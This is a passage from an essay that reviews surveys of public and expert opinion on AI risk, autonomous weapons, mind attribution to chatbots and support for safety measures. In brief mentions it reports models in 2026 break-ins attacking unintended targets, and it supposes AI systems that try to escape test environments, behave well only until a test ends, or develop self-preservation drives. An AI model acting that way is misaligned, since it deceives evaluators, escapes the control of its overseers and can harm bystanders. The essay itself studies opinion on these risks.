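Some critics still suspect a bias towards alarm, partly because organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that prioritises existential risk, have funded AI Impacts. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, pointed out that the survey also left out AI ethics conferences. The best answer to the suspicion is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had given the social effects of very advanced AI little or no thought, and who therefore can't have been enthusiasts for the subject.

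Grace also defends asking for numbers. She argues that every AI policy is a bet about the future, even if nobody states the odds, and that people used to claim that nobody working in AI worried about extinction. Asking for the single greatest worry is a poor test of that claim, because a result of 3% is possible whether nearly everyone in the field sees a serious risk or hardly anyone does. A survey that asked the same researchers for a ranking and probabilities, with weapons, other misuse and loss of control as separate items, would settle much of the argument. It would need to be recent, because both existing sets of answers date from before the 2026 break-ins and before most developers used AI agents.

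### Autonomous weapons

A fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets with no human involvement, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). With such a weapon, misuse and loss of control can be the same event. For example, a commander might send a swarm of drones to destroy tanks, knowing that their recognition software is unreliable. If the drones start attacking buses, which nobody intended, and the enemy has jammed the radio link that could call them back, the commander has both misused the drones and lost control of them.

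Zador and LeCun argued that robot armies would remain under human command, but a fully autonomous weapon weakens that command from the moment of launch. Something similar happened in the 2026 break-ins, when people told models to attack one target and the models attacked somebody else. People who put weapons first therefore have a reason to care about alignment, even if they are sure that no machine will ever want anything.

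People who work in national security seem to worry about both dangers. The Institute for Security and Technology surveyed more than a hundred of them, and most put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they found acceptable. They disagreed about whether a loss of control would be visible before it mattered. The respondents were invited experts, not a random sample, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the project.

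The dispute is already happening. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its products for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of US citizens. Human Rights Watch, which opposes such weapons, reports that a Defense Department memo of January 2026 apparently removed a requirement that operators of autonomous weapons be able to exercise appropriate human judgement.

Americans are more likely to support developing autonomous weapons if other countries build them first. *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, by Vigers and Lall, reports a Gallup survey of 3,128 adults in April and May 2025, in which 48% opposed the United States developing these weapons and 39% were in favour. When asked to suppose that other countries had built them first, 53% were in favour and 32% opposed. Strong support rose by 13 points to 25%, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until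 China builds them* (2025). In the same survey, 87% thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would attack the United States with AI within twenty years.

People can consistently oppose a weapon and still want it if an enemy has it. But this shift in opinion means that fear of AI weapons may not lead to restraint, because people who fear weapons in other hands may see building more of their own as the remedy.

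Polls from 2026 suggest that Americans are more willing to study these weapons than to use them. In February, Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026) asked 1,976 adults about AI-controlled weapons. It found that 21% wanted the country to develop and deploy them, 49% wanted research without deployment, and 13% opposed even research. Gallup's earlier poll asked only about development and didn't offer research without deployment as an option, so the lower figure doesn't mean that support had halved.

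In the same poll, 79% said that a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. Rocco's *New Poll* describes a survey for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation in which 75% agreed with a milder statement, that such decisions should involve meaningful human judgement. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 51% opposed the military using AI to select targets and 36% supported it. The youngest adults opposed it by 69% to 24%, while the oldest supported it by 47% to 32%.

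Many of these opinions may be loosely held. In Morning Consult's poll, 56% of respondents had heard little or nothing about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, even though the poll ran at the height of the dispute. When Morning Consult had people rate their concerns separately instead of choosing between them, 53% were very concerned about other nations using military AI against the United States, and 54% about AI making errors in high-stakes military situations with no human to intervene.

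## How the public pictures AI and its risks

Most of the people who answered those polls have never trained a model or written a program. They know AI from news, films and chatbots that answer in fluent sentences. The evidence only partly supports the idea that this makes them more likely than engineers to see a mind in it.

### What makes a chatbot seem to have a mind

*AI models as consciousness attributors* describes a survey about conversations with language models. A model seemed conscious mainly when it reflected on its own thinking or expressed emotion, and its apparent knowledge mattered less. The same cue made some respondents more inclined to see consciousness and others less. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* mentions similar triggers, including phrases such as "I might be wrong" and references to a personal past. Developers can train a chatbot to use or avoid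 such phrases, so the phrases are poor evidence of whether it is conscious.

The same paper summarises a 2024 study by Colombatto and Fleming, in which most of the American participants attributed at least some conscious experience to language models. Participants who were more familiar with AI did so more. This seems to count against the idea that people see minds in chatbots out of ignorance, although using a chatbot often is not the same as understanding how it works. Technical expertise doesn't always prevent people from seeing minds in chatbots either. In 2022 a Google engineer claimed that the company's internal chatbot, LaMDA, was sentient, on the grounds that it could discuss emotions, morality and self-awareness. Google and other scientists rejected the claim.

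According to a review cited in *The Embodied Hijack*, users also consistently ascribe beliefs, intentions and goals to AI systems that they acknowledge have none. They have a practical reason to do so. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* points out that you can predict what ChatGPT will say by thinking of it as a helpful, honest assistant with beliefs and goals to match, which is an example of Dennett's intentional stance. Someone who says a chatbot "wanted" to please her may mean it literally, or may just be using a short way to describe what it did.

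### Companions, tools and machines

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a short video changes how much of a mind people attribute to language models. In November 2024, the researchers recruited 489 American adults with no specialist background in computing or AI and randomly assigned them to watch one of three videos or none. One video presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text. Another presented them as tools and described what they are good for, and the third presented them as possible social companions with intentions of their own. Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities. The researchers excluded 19 people who had rushed or failed an attention check, leaving 470.

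| Kind of capacity | Average after the companion video | Average in the other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, such as remembering things | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, including having intentions | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological, such as feeling tired | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised the cognitive and emotional ratings by about half a point. The effect remained when the researchers left out five capacities the video had mentioned, and it appeared again among 604 new participants in August 2025. The machine and tool videos did not change the ratings. Perhaps these viewers already thought of chatbots roughly as machines or tools.

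The low scores in the middle row are more direct evidence about the no-volition view than the effect of the video is. In the 2025 study, Chen and colleagues asked about five capacities from that group: free will, thoughts, intentions, beliefs and self-awareness. These received an average rating of 2.19 out of 7, even though a quarter of the participants had just watched the companion video. Reasoning, knowledge, memory, computation and intelligence averaged 5.22. People without technical training thus saw chatbots as clever but as having very little will of their own.

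This is compatible with what Colombatto and Fleming found, because any rating above the lowest counts as "at least some" consciousness. Suppose ten people rate a chatbot's consciousness from 1 to 7. Four answer 1, three answer 2, two answer 3 and one answers 5. The average is 2.1, but six of the ten have attributed some consciousness to it.

Seeing AI as a tool does not necessarily make people more careful with it. In the first study, viewers of the tool video trusted language models' output more than viewers of the companion video (4.77 versus 4.31). In the second, participants answered eight hard factual questions with help from a fictitious chatbot called Theta. They gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, whichever video they had seen. The machine video made a difference only when Theta contradicted itself. Its viewers then agreed with Theta 57% of the time, compared with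 62% for participants as a whole. Chen and colleagues measured these effects right after a single video, so how long they last is unknown.

### What the public and the experts expect

In *Misalignments in AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) presented 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the German public with the same 71 statements about AI ten years from now. (The public sample is given as 1,110 in the abstract, but they recruited 1,354 people and excluded 254, which leaves 1,100.) A journal later published the work as *Charting the AI perception gap* (2026). The public sample matched the German population in age, gender, social status and region. The researchers recruited the experts, about two-thirds of whom lived in Germany, through their own contacts and addresses in journals and conference papers.

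Each person rated 15 statements picked at random, saying how likely each was, how risky for them personally, how useful, and how good or bad it would be if it came true. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from -100 to +100, with zero as the midpoint. These are the average ratings of likelihood for the statements closest to the dispute about agency, with one about misuse for comparison:

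| In ten years | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI has its own consciousness | -51.7 | -10.7 |
| AI considers humans a threat | -46.7 | -11.6 |
| AI destroys humanity | -76.0 | -19.8 |
| Humans can no longer control AI | -24.2 | +18.1 |
| AI makes independent decisions that affect our lives | +56.9 | +33.6 |
| AI can optimise itself | +58.0 | +45.0 |
| AI acts according to moral concepts | +11.1 | -32.1 |
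| Criminals misuse AI | +90.5 | +67.7 |

The public was more open than the experts to the idea of a conscious or hostile AI, though on average it still considered both unlikely. But the experts were at least as likely as the public to expect AI that makes its own decisions and improves itself, and much more likely to expect AI that behaves morally. So lay people accept AI agency more readily than experts when "agency" means an inner life and hostility toward humanity, but these figures don't suggest that they do when it means acting without instructions.

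Even the difference over consciousness may be smaller than it looks. The public's averages cluster near the middle of the scale, which people may well choose when they have no idea whether something will happen. An average of -10.7 could reflect uncertainty as much as openness to conscious machines. Uncertainty is a poor explanation for the answers about control, because the two groups are on opposite sides of the midpoint.

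The experts' figures are also imprecise. Each of the 119 experts rated 15 of the 71 statements, so only about 25 rated any one statement, and an average from so few people could easily be off by 20 points. The gaps over consciousness and control are about twice that size, but the gap over self-optimisation could be due to chance. The groups also differed in more than expertise, since the experts were mostly men and had a median age of 36.5, compared with 51 for the public. The experts were academics, who may not think as working engineers do. Half of the AI professionals in Field's survey expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation, so not all technical people rule out AI with aims of its own.

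The two groups agreed about misuse. Of the 71 statements, both rated the one about criminals the riskiest. The experts also rated it the most likely, while the public rated it second most likely, just behind self-driving cars. Both groups placed AI that determines warfare near the top of their lists of risks. People who write software are therefore not the only ones who put human misuse first.

Some of the ratings are hard to take literally. The public rated criminal misuse (-66.1) as worse than the destruction of humanity (-43.4), although the question asked how they would feel about each if it came true. Presumably many people thought extinction too far-fetched to rate seriously. Participants completed the questionnaire in about ten minutes, and Brauner and colleagues describe the answers as emotional reactions rather than considered judgements.

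### Weighing risk against benefit

Overall, the public saw more risk in the 71 statements than the experts did (34.7 against 19.3) and less benefit (-5.2 against +15.3). Brauner and colleagues then asked how each group combines the two. For every participant they averaged the ratings of risk, benefit and overall value, and fitted an equation to each group. With all three measured from -1 to +1, the equations are roughly:

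- Experts: value = -0.10 - 0.20 × risk + 0.62 × benefit
- Public: value = -0.04 - 0.36 × risk + 0.70 × benefit

One step up the six-point scale is a change of 0.4. In the equations, seeing one step more risk goes with an overall judgement about 0.14 lower among the public, but only 0.08 lower among experts. Seeing one step more benefit goes with a judgement 0.28 higher among the public and 0.25 higher among experts. Risk therefore counts about half as much as benefit for the public, and about a third as much for experts. The equations compare different people at one moment, so they don't show that someone who learned of a new risk would change their opinion by that amount.

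Members of the public who saw more risk in AI tended to see less use in it (a correlation of -0.64). The correlation was much weaker among experts (-0.30), so they could more easily see AI as both dangerous and useful. American research found a similar difference. In *Whose AI?*, Bao, Krause and colleagues divided a sample of 2,700 Americans into five groups by their views of AI, and called those who saw both high risks and high benefits "ambivalent". In the later survey by Bao, Calice and Brossard, AI scientists were about twice as likely as the public to be ambivalent in this sense.

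The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *AI Topline* (2026), an October 2025 survey of 2,519 American adults, describes the public as having mixed views, much as it did in 2022. This doesn't necessarily mean that many individuals are ambivalent, because the averages would also look balanced if half the population saw only danger and the other half only benefits.

### Why some Americans rejected the extinction statement

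In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The research organisation Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed with it and 26% disagreed. It then showed the statement to a new sample of 1,101 people recruited online, asked them to explain their answers, and categorised the reasons given by the 342 who disagreed, some of whom gave more than one.

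| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36.0% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| AI is or will be under our control | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of harm, for example because it has no feelings | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no body | 0.6% |

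The most common reason is a comparison between AI and other problems rather than a theory about AI. The statement encouraged this comparison by naming pandemics and nuclear war. Respondents younger than the median age gave this kind of reason more often than older ones (43.3% compared with 27.8%), and many respondents mentioned climate change. People who give this reason may still want governments to reduce the risk from AI.

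"Not yet" depends on an unstated folk theory. Many respondents saw no reason to worry about extinction from AI now because AI can't cause it today. This follows only if people will see the danger in time and can respond quickly once they do, which Wiener doubted in 1960.

Respondents who cited human control often repeated a version of Lovelace's argument that AI can't do anything people haven't programmed or told it to do. Others reasoned that companies already control AI completely, because chatbots filter out illegal or sexual content. Filtering shows that developers can influence some of a system's behaviour, but not that they can control all of it. Those who said AI can't be dangerous because it isn't sentient were making Andreessen's argument that only living things have goals.

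Only the control and incapability answers come close to the no-volition view, and they came from at most 47 people, or about 4% of everyone surveyed. Others probably held the view without mentioning it. It may be behind some of the flat denials that AI will cause extinction, and people who hold it can still agree with the statement if they expect someone to use AI to end the world. Rethink Priorities also warns that people may invent reasons afterwards. Still, the Americans who rejected the statement argued much more about priorities and timing than about whether a machine can want something.

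In another Rethink Priorities survey, only 13% of respondents put the probability of extinction from AI at zero. The median estimate was 15%, three times the AI researchers' median for extinction or permanent disempowerment. Neither number deserves much weight, because the wording of such questions can change people's estimates considerably.

### Which dangers people name

The research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Zhang and Johnson report in *AI becomes a top global concern* that just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, which put it ahead of immigration and energy security. The most common fears included losing jobs, losing control of advanced AI, and misuse by bad actors. Many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control". Americans and Canadians were the most pessimistic about AI's effect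 on society, and Nigerians were the most optimistic.

In *What concerns people about AI?*, an October 2025 study by Travis M., 403 Americans rated 16 concerns one at a time. Misinformation ranked first, scams and manipulation second, authoritarian control third, job losses fourth and autonomous weapons sixth. Loss of control ranked much lower, with "superintelligence", an AI that surpasses people at everything and might harm humanity, in thirteenth place. The suffering of AI systems came last.

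Much of this difference could come from the choice of items on the list. Travis M. divided human misuse into several concerns, three of which took the top three places. It split fear of losing control between superintelligence and an item about people gradually handing decisions to AI, which came seventh. On a list with one entry each for misuse, jobs and loss of control, loss of control could not have ranked below third. Travis M. also left out environmental damage, so it could not be ranked, although it was near the top for the web developers in Greif's survey.

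Thirteenth place also makes people seem less concerned than they were. On a scale from 0 to 4, every concern except AI suffering averaged above 2, the score for "somewhat concerned", and many of the gaps between neighbouring items were within the margin of error. People who worried about one danger also tended to worry about the others, which a ranking doesn't show, and neither did Quinnipiac's question about people's greater concern.

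Participants who rated their knowledge of AI highly were also no more or less worried than the rest, although only ten of the 403 called themselves experts. Political outlook did not predict overall concern either. The University of Wisconsin–Madison likewise found that AI was not a polarised issue, though Republicans and Democrats differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind.

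Some of the most common fears about AI don't depend on whether people think it has a will. In *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, respondents generally expected AI to raise companies' profits, but few expected it to raise wages or hiring. On this theory, AI threatens workers because it does exactly what its owners want.

People also worry that well-meaning scientists will make something they did not intend. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) found that Americans thought less well of AI scientists than of climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they believed AI science is causing unintended consequences. A poll that asks people to choose between humans who use AI to do harm and AI agents that do harm on their own has no obvious option for this worry.

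## Which safety measures each belief leads people to support

Someone who worries that scientists will make something they did not intend could want tests before release, a slowdown, or better scientists. Folk theories narrow the choice, because people who think they know where harm comes from have a reason to intervene there. The table lists remedies inferred from four common beliefs, and none of its rows is based on survey or other data.

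| Belief | Measures it points to | How someone could hold the belief and reject the measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI has no will of its own, so any danger comes from people | Liability for users who do harm; limits on what people may use AI for | She thinks the laws against fraud and assault already cover harm done with AI |
| Military use is the danger to deal with first | Arms-control treaties; export rules that keep advanced chips from rival armies | He expects rivals to cheat and wants his own country to build the weapons first |
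| AI systems are, or will become, agents with goals | Testing before release; alignment research; a slowdown | She thinks a clever system would behave well until the test was over, and that a slowdown would hand the lead to less careful developers |
| AI is overhyped and does less than its sellers claim | Consumer protection, such as penalties for false claims about products | He thinks disappointed customers will punish the sellers without the state's help |

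People with different theories can also want the same measure. Testing before release might catch a model that explains how to grow a dangerous virus, or one that tries to break out of its test environment. Someone who thinks AI has no goals still has good reason to want the first test, but may see no point in the second. Export rules on chips hold back both a rival's army and its largest AI projects, so they could appeal to people who fear weapons and people who fear runaway systems.

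To support a safety measure, a person with a theory of the danger must also think that the danger is serious enough to justify the measure's drawbacks, that the measure would reduce the danger, and that whoever enforces it would do so competently. Two programmers could agree that AI systems will have goals but vote differently on a measure because one of them thinks regulators are incompetent. Researchers have measured several of these further beliefs, but they have seldom asked about the theories themselves.

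### Perceived risk

Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed a survey of 1,099 American adults from May to July 2023. They measured perceived risk as each person's average agreement, from 1 to 7, with four statements: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that it may harm the respondent, people in the USA and future generations. In the same way, they scored support for slowing AI development through public campaigns and government regulation, and for banning general AI smarter than humans, data centres large enough to train it, and the development of sentient AI. Average support was a little above the midpoint of 4, at 4.79 for a slowdown and 4.71 for bans.

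People who scored one standard deviation higher on perceived risk scored 0.49 standard deviations higher on support for a slowdown and 0.59 higher on support for bans. These figures compare people of the same age, sex, ethnicity, income, education and politics, who come across AI equally often and have the same trust in governments, AI companies and AI systems. A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average, and here it was about 1.6 points for each score. Someone who scores 1.6 points higher on perceived risk would therefore be expected to score about 0.8 points higher on support for a slowdown and almost a full point higher on support for bans. Bullock and colleagues count coefficients above 0.5, such as the one for bans, as large.

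The coefficients don't show that fear raises support, let alone that it does so by 49% or 59%. Someone who wants a ban because a politician she admires has proposed one may then find the dangers more convincing. Someone who distrusts all new technology may both call AI harmful and want it stopped. Either would produce a positive coefficient, and the regression did not account for general distrust of technology. Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test for causes with these data. Experiments that try to change people's support come closer to doing so.

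The risk score also groups together people with opposite theories. Someone who expects armies to turn AI on civilians and someone who expects a system to escape its makers could both strongly agree that AI may harm future generations. The regression therefore shows that people who see more danger want more done about it, but not which danger they expect.

One question did come close to the dispute over agency: whether the creators of an AI can control all current and future versions of it. Bullock and colleagues averaged the answers with those to two questions about trusting AI companies, so their results don't show how this belief alone relates to policy. The paper gives this question's average as 4.84, the same as for another question, which looks like a copying error. The average for the combined score implies about 3.4, on the doubtful side of "not sure". The data are public, so anyone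 could analyse the question separately.

### Trust in whoever would enforce the rules

Bullock and colleagues conclude that people who trust the government more are more in favour of regulating AI, but this holds only in a regression that compares people of similar background who trust AI companies and AI systems equally. In the raw data, people who said they trusted governments were somewhat less likely to want a slowdown (a correlation of -0.28). They also tended to trust AI companies and AI systems, and people with that kind of trust tended to oppose a slowdown.

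Even then, much of the link between trust in government and support for a slowdown may reflect whether people think regulation would work. The main measure of trust combines one question about trust with two about whether governments have the power to regulate AI. In a regression that also includes perceived risk, this measure has a coefficient of 0.16 for support for a slowdown. When the researchers used only the question about trust, the coefficient fell to 0.08.

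Trust and personal background add little once perceived risk is counted. The full regression accounts for 46% of the variation in support for a slowdown and the same share for bans. Perceived risk alone would account for about 36% and 41% respectively, the squares of its correlations with support for each policy (0.60 and 0.64). Age, sex, income, education, politics and all three kinds of trust together add the remaining ten and five percentage points, roughly. Trust could still matter indirectly, since people who trusted AI systems more also saw less risk in AI (a correlation of -0.43).

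### AI that can feel

In a May 2024 survey by Dreksler and colleagues, AI researchers and American adults gave very different answers about what should be done about AI with subjective experience. Respondents answered on a scale from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Statement about AI with subjective experience | Researchers' average | Public's average |
|---|---|---|
| Governments should regulate now | -0.09 | 0.81 |
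| Governments should regulate once such systems exist or soon will | -0.10 | 0.01 |
| Governments should ban such systems | -0.91 | -0.13 |
| Developers should never build such systems | -0.70 | 0.20 |
| Developers should put safeguards in place now | 0.79 | 1.43 |

The researchers were divided, with 41% wanting regulation now and 40% not wanting it, so their average of -0.09 reflects disagreement rather than indifference. Among the public, 66% wanted regulation now. Still, 78% of the researchers rejected the idea that governments should never regulate such systems, so perhaps most of them expect regulation and disagree about when it should start. Each person rated only seven of fourteen statements, though, so these percentages come from overlapping but not identical groups.

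Sixty-eight percent of researchers wanted developers to introduce safeguards now, while only 41% wanted governments to pass laws now. Some may trust companies more than the state. Others may have found "safeguards" easier to agree with than "regulation", especially as the statement didn't specify which harms the safeguards would prevent.

These answers are a poor guide to what either group wants for ordinary chatbots, because an AI that can feel raises the question of whether people might mistreat it. Dreksler and colleagues say they can't separate concern for humans from concern for the AI. Both seem to be present. Among the public, 59% thought AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it, as did 46% of researchers.

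Participants in a small experiment within the same survey showed concern for the AI. They imagined working at a technology company and believing that its largest model had subjective experience. Some read that the company had nothing in place to make painful experiences less likely. Their support for the project was about 0.9 points lower than that of participants who read nothing about safeguards. Participants were randomly assigned to the two groups, so reading that safeguards were missing caused the drop.

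Opinions on AI sentience may also be unstable because the subject is so unfamiliar. In 2023, the Americans in Bullock and colleagues' survey leaned towards a global ban on developing sentience in AI, with an average of 4.82 out of 7. A year later, the public in the other survey leaned slightly against a government ban. However, the surveys used different questions and samples, and Bullock and colleagues warn that their survey's focus on risk and safety may have influenced people's answers.

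Dreksler and colleagues also asked when AI would be capable of "having and acting on desires, preferences, and other motivational states". 6% of researchers answered "never", compared with 27% of the public, and 26% of researchers thought that such a system already existed in 2024, compared with 14% of the public. Yet researchers wanted fewer restrictions than the public did, which suggests that belief in AI agency is not enough to make people want restrictions.

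This comparison is evidence against a simple link between belief and remedy, but it doesn't show that the belief has no effect. Researchers differ from the public in many other ways, including their jobs. Within each group, the people who expected AI to have motives might still have been the ones who wanted regulation.

Field's finding that 37% of AI professionals expect future AIs to be tools without goals also seems to clash with the 6% of researchers who ruled out motives. But another 24% of the researchers answered "2100 or later", and some of them would probably call everything built before then a tool. The word "will" also makes a difference, because a quarter of the same researchers said AI would never have free will, about four times as many as ruled out motives. A person can therefore deny that AI will ever have a will of its own, in the sense of free choice, and still expect it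 to act on desires.

### Values and careful management

The best evidence on skilled non-specialists and policy is older, dating from spring 2021. For *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (2023), O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues surveyed 3,524 American adults and 425 students who had just finished an AI course in an online master's programme at Georgia Tech. Most of the students had jobs. About 64% worked in computer science or software engineering but not specifically in AI, and 12% worked directly in AI.

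The students were far more enthusiastic than the public about using AI (by 1.17 points on a five-point scale), but about as willing to have the government regulate it (a difference of 0.02 points). They were somewhat more likely to agree that somebody should manage AI carefully (0.28 points). In 2021, at least, liking AI did not make technical people hostile to regulation. The researchers in the 2024 survey were less willing than the public to regulate, but they were answering questions about AI with subjective experience, and most were academics.

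O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also asked about six uses of AI, including medical diagnosis, self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. The public gave much the same answers about all six, but the students strongly supported AI for diagnosis and driving and were wary of it in weapons and in predicting crime. They were also much more likely than the public to want government regulation of those last two uses. These technical students wanted the remedy that follows from the weapons-first view, but they may not have held that view, because nobody asked them which danger to deal with first. Everyone read a short description of each use before answering, and the one for weapons mentioned a "reckless arms race".

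The researchers then tested how far values explain the public's support for regulation. They measured individualism, egalitarianism, a general dislike of risk, and scepticism about technology, and asked whether AI would benefit the respondent and society. Together with personal background, these factors explained 20.1% of the variation in support for government regulation. Removing the direct influence of the four values from the model reduced this figure to 8.4%, while removing the influence of expected benefits instead reduced it only to 19.0%.

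How much people expected to benefit from AI predicted whether they wanted it used, but was a poor predictor of whether they wanted it regulated. Older and more conservative Americans, for example, expected less benefit from AI but were also less in favour of regulating it. A campaign that persuades such people that AI is useless to them might therefore not increase their support for regulation.

O’Shaughnessy and colleagues cannot show that values matter more than beliefs about AI's dangers, because their model included expected benefits but not perceived risks or beliefs about agency. One of their four "values", scepticism about technology, is also partly a belief about danger. They measured it with statements such as "technology has become dangerous and unmanageable", which is close to a folk theory of losing control. Bullock and colleagues included fear of AI but not general distrust of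 technology, while O’Shaughnessy and colleagues included distrust but not fear, so neither study can show which of the two matters more.

### What Germans thought of the European rules

People may also judge a new measure by what they think of existing ones. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, used a telephone survey of 1,506 people that a polling firm carried out for the German government in June 2023. The respondents all lived in Germany, although the paper describes the data as European. The researchers fitted a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows link answers that help to predict one another. Each answer has a table of probabilities that depend on the answers whose arrows point to it.

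In the network, 90% of people want legal requirements for AI. Support varies with their opinion of the European Union's AI rules, which were still a proposal at the time:

| View of the EU rules | Share of people | Share of them who want legal requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Not strict enough | 31.8% | 93.4% |
| Appropriate | 48.9% | 92.2% |
| Too strict | 11.4% | 72.9% |
| Don't know | 7.9% | 87.6% |

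Cremaschi and colleagues report that views of the EU rules explain 32.9% of the variation in support for legal requirements, but the numbers in their tables give about 4.5%. Their formula divides the variation between the four groups' averages by the total variation, which is 0.0040 ÷ 0.0897. The same correction lowers the figure for having seen AI in the media from 12.3% to 1.7%. The ranking of the influences may well be right, but they are all much weaker than the paper suggests.

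Even 4.5% may overstate the role of existing policy. Only 23% of people had heard of the EU rules, yet 92% had an opinion on whether they were strict enough. Many probably formed that opinion during the call, and some may have said "too strict" to mean that they didn't want rules. Support for legal requirements differed modestly by voting intention, at 94% among people who intended to vote for the left, 88% among those who intended to vote for the right and 84% among everyone else.

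The network also includes the fear that AI will become uncontrollable, which is closer to the dispute about agency. Of those who strongly agreed that it will, 48% thought the EU rules were not strict enough, compared with 17% of those who strongly disagreed. Carrying these probabilities through to the network's next step gives about 91% of the first group and 88% of the second wanting some kind of legal requirement. The fear was associated with wanting stricter rules but made little difference to whether people wanted rules at all, so a survey question about only the latter could miss most of the effect of such a belief.

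Still, fearing uncontrollable AI is not the same as believing that AI has goals. The arrows also don't prove causation, because Cremaschi and colleagues ruled out some of them in advance and all the answers came from a single interview.

### What nobody has measured among engineers

No published study seems to have measured both engineers' belief in AI agency and their support for specific safety measures. Field came closest by asking AI professionals whether future AIs will be tools and how soon they would like AGI, but someone can want AGI later without supporting a law to delay it. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues asked working programmers about regulation but not about agency.

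Dreksler and colleagues asked AI researchers about both AI motives and policy, although the policy questions were only about AI with subjective experience. They tested whether age, gender, politics, religion and use of AI predicted people's answers, but not whether expecting AI to have motives did. Someone with their data could check this in an afternoon. Only 253 researchers gave an opinion on regulating now, so about 16 of them are likely to have said that AI will never have motives. A more informative comparison would be between the 65 or so who thought AI already had motives and the 75 or so who answered "2100 or later" or "never".

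## How these beliefs reach lawmakers and companies

Few people with a theory of AI draft laws or decide what a company sells, but they can influence those who do by signing a letter, paying a lobbyist or sitting on a committee. It is often hard to tell whether they took their position because of what they believe about AI or adopted the belief because it suits them. An investor who profits from the idea that AI has no goals could still be right about it, but his motives help predict what would change his mind. New evidence about AI might persuade him if he started from the theory, but he will probably look for another argument if he adopted the theory because it was profitable.

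Management researchers use the term "strategic frame" for a frame that a firm or industry adopts on purpose. Anthis and colleagues retell the example of the recycling industry, which in the postwar decades disliked the phrase "resource recovery" because it grouped recycling with burning rubbish. The industry's supporters shifted the discussion to "resource recovery and recycling", and the industry grew rapidly. Frames also catch on more easily when they fit what people already want, so people's beliefs usually match their interests, and the cases where the two conflict are more informative.

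### Employees

In April 2018, about 3,000 Google employees asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the company's part in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out vehicles and other objects in drone footage. Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project* prints their letter in full. They wrote that Google "should not be in the business of war". Diane Greene, a Google director, had assured staff that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons, but the employees replied that the military could easily use it to help with these tasks once Google had delivered it. They were worried about what people would do with a working system, and none of their arguments depends on whether AI can have goals.

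The Google employees who protested the military contract had no obvious selfish reason to do so, and several resigned, which suggests they were sincere. But they also told Pichai that the contract would damage Google's brand and make it harder to recruit. Management could act on that warning without sharing their views on war. Google chose not to renew the contract and published a pledge not to develop AI for weapons (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). It removed the pledge in February 2025.

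Google employees protested again in spring 2026, when the company was agreeing to let the US military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Close to 600 employees signed a letter against the deal, and the number later reached about a thousand, but Google went ahead. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened the staff's bargaining power and that Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists they once used to organise. The different outcome is rough evidence that Google dropped Maven because of pressure from its employees, rather than because its managers had come to share their view of weapons.

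But other things had also changed. OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms, and the Pentagon had ordered its contractors to stop using products from Anthropic, which had refused those terms. Records of the 2018 decision would be better evidence, particularly if they showed that Google turned down military work its staff didn't know about.

The employees' reasons had also broadened since 2018. In the new letter, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026), they warned that AI systems "can centralize power", which is a worry about people, and "do make mistakes", which is a worry about machines. One researcher at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, told Nolan that today's language models are too large and slow to run on a drone, but he objected to the contract because it set a precedent for more capable systems.

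*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter from employees of several AI companies, states that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research. It warns that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing this work.

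Like the Maven letter, this one doesn't attribute goals to AI. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, compared AI that builds better AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, which has no goals. So a programmer who is sure that AI has no will of its own could sign the letter, unless he also thinks that all the danger comes from people misusing AI.

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) contains a copy of the list of signatories, saved on the day of publication. Of the 1,134 names, 533 came from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Recruiters, salespeople and network engineers signed alongside researchers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also signed, which makes this very different from the revolt over Maven. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI helped shape the wording, and its chief executive,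 Sam Altman, had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials.

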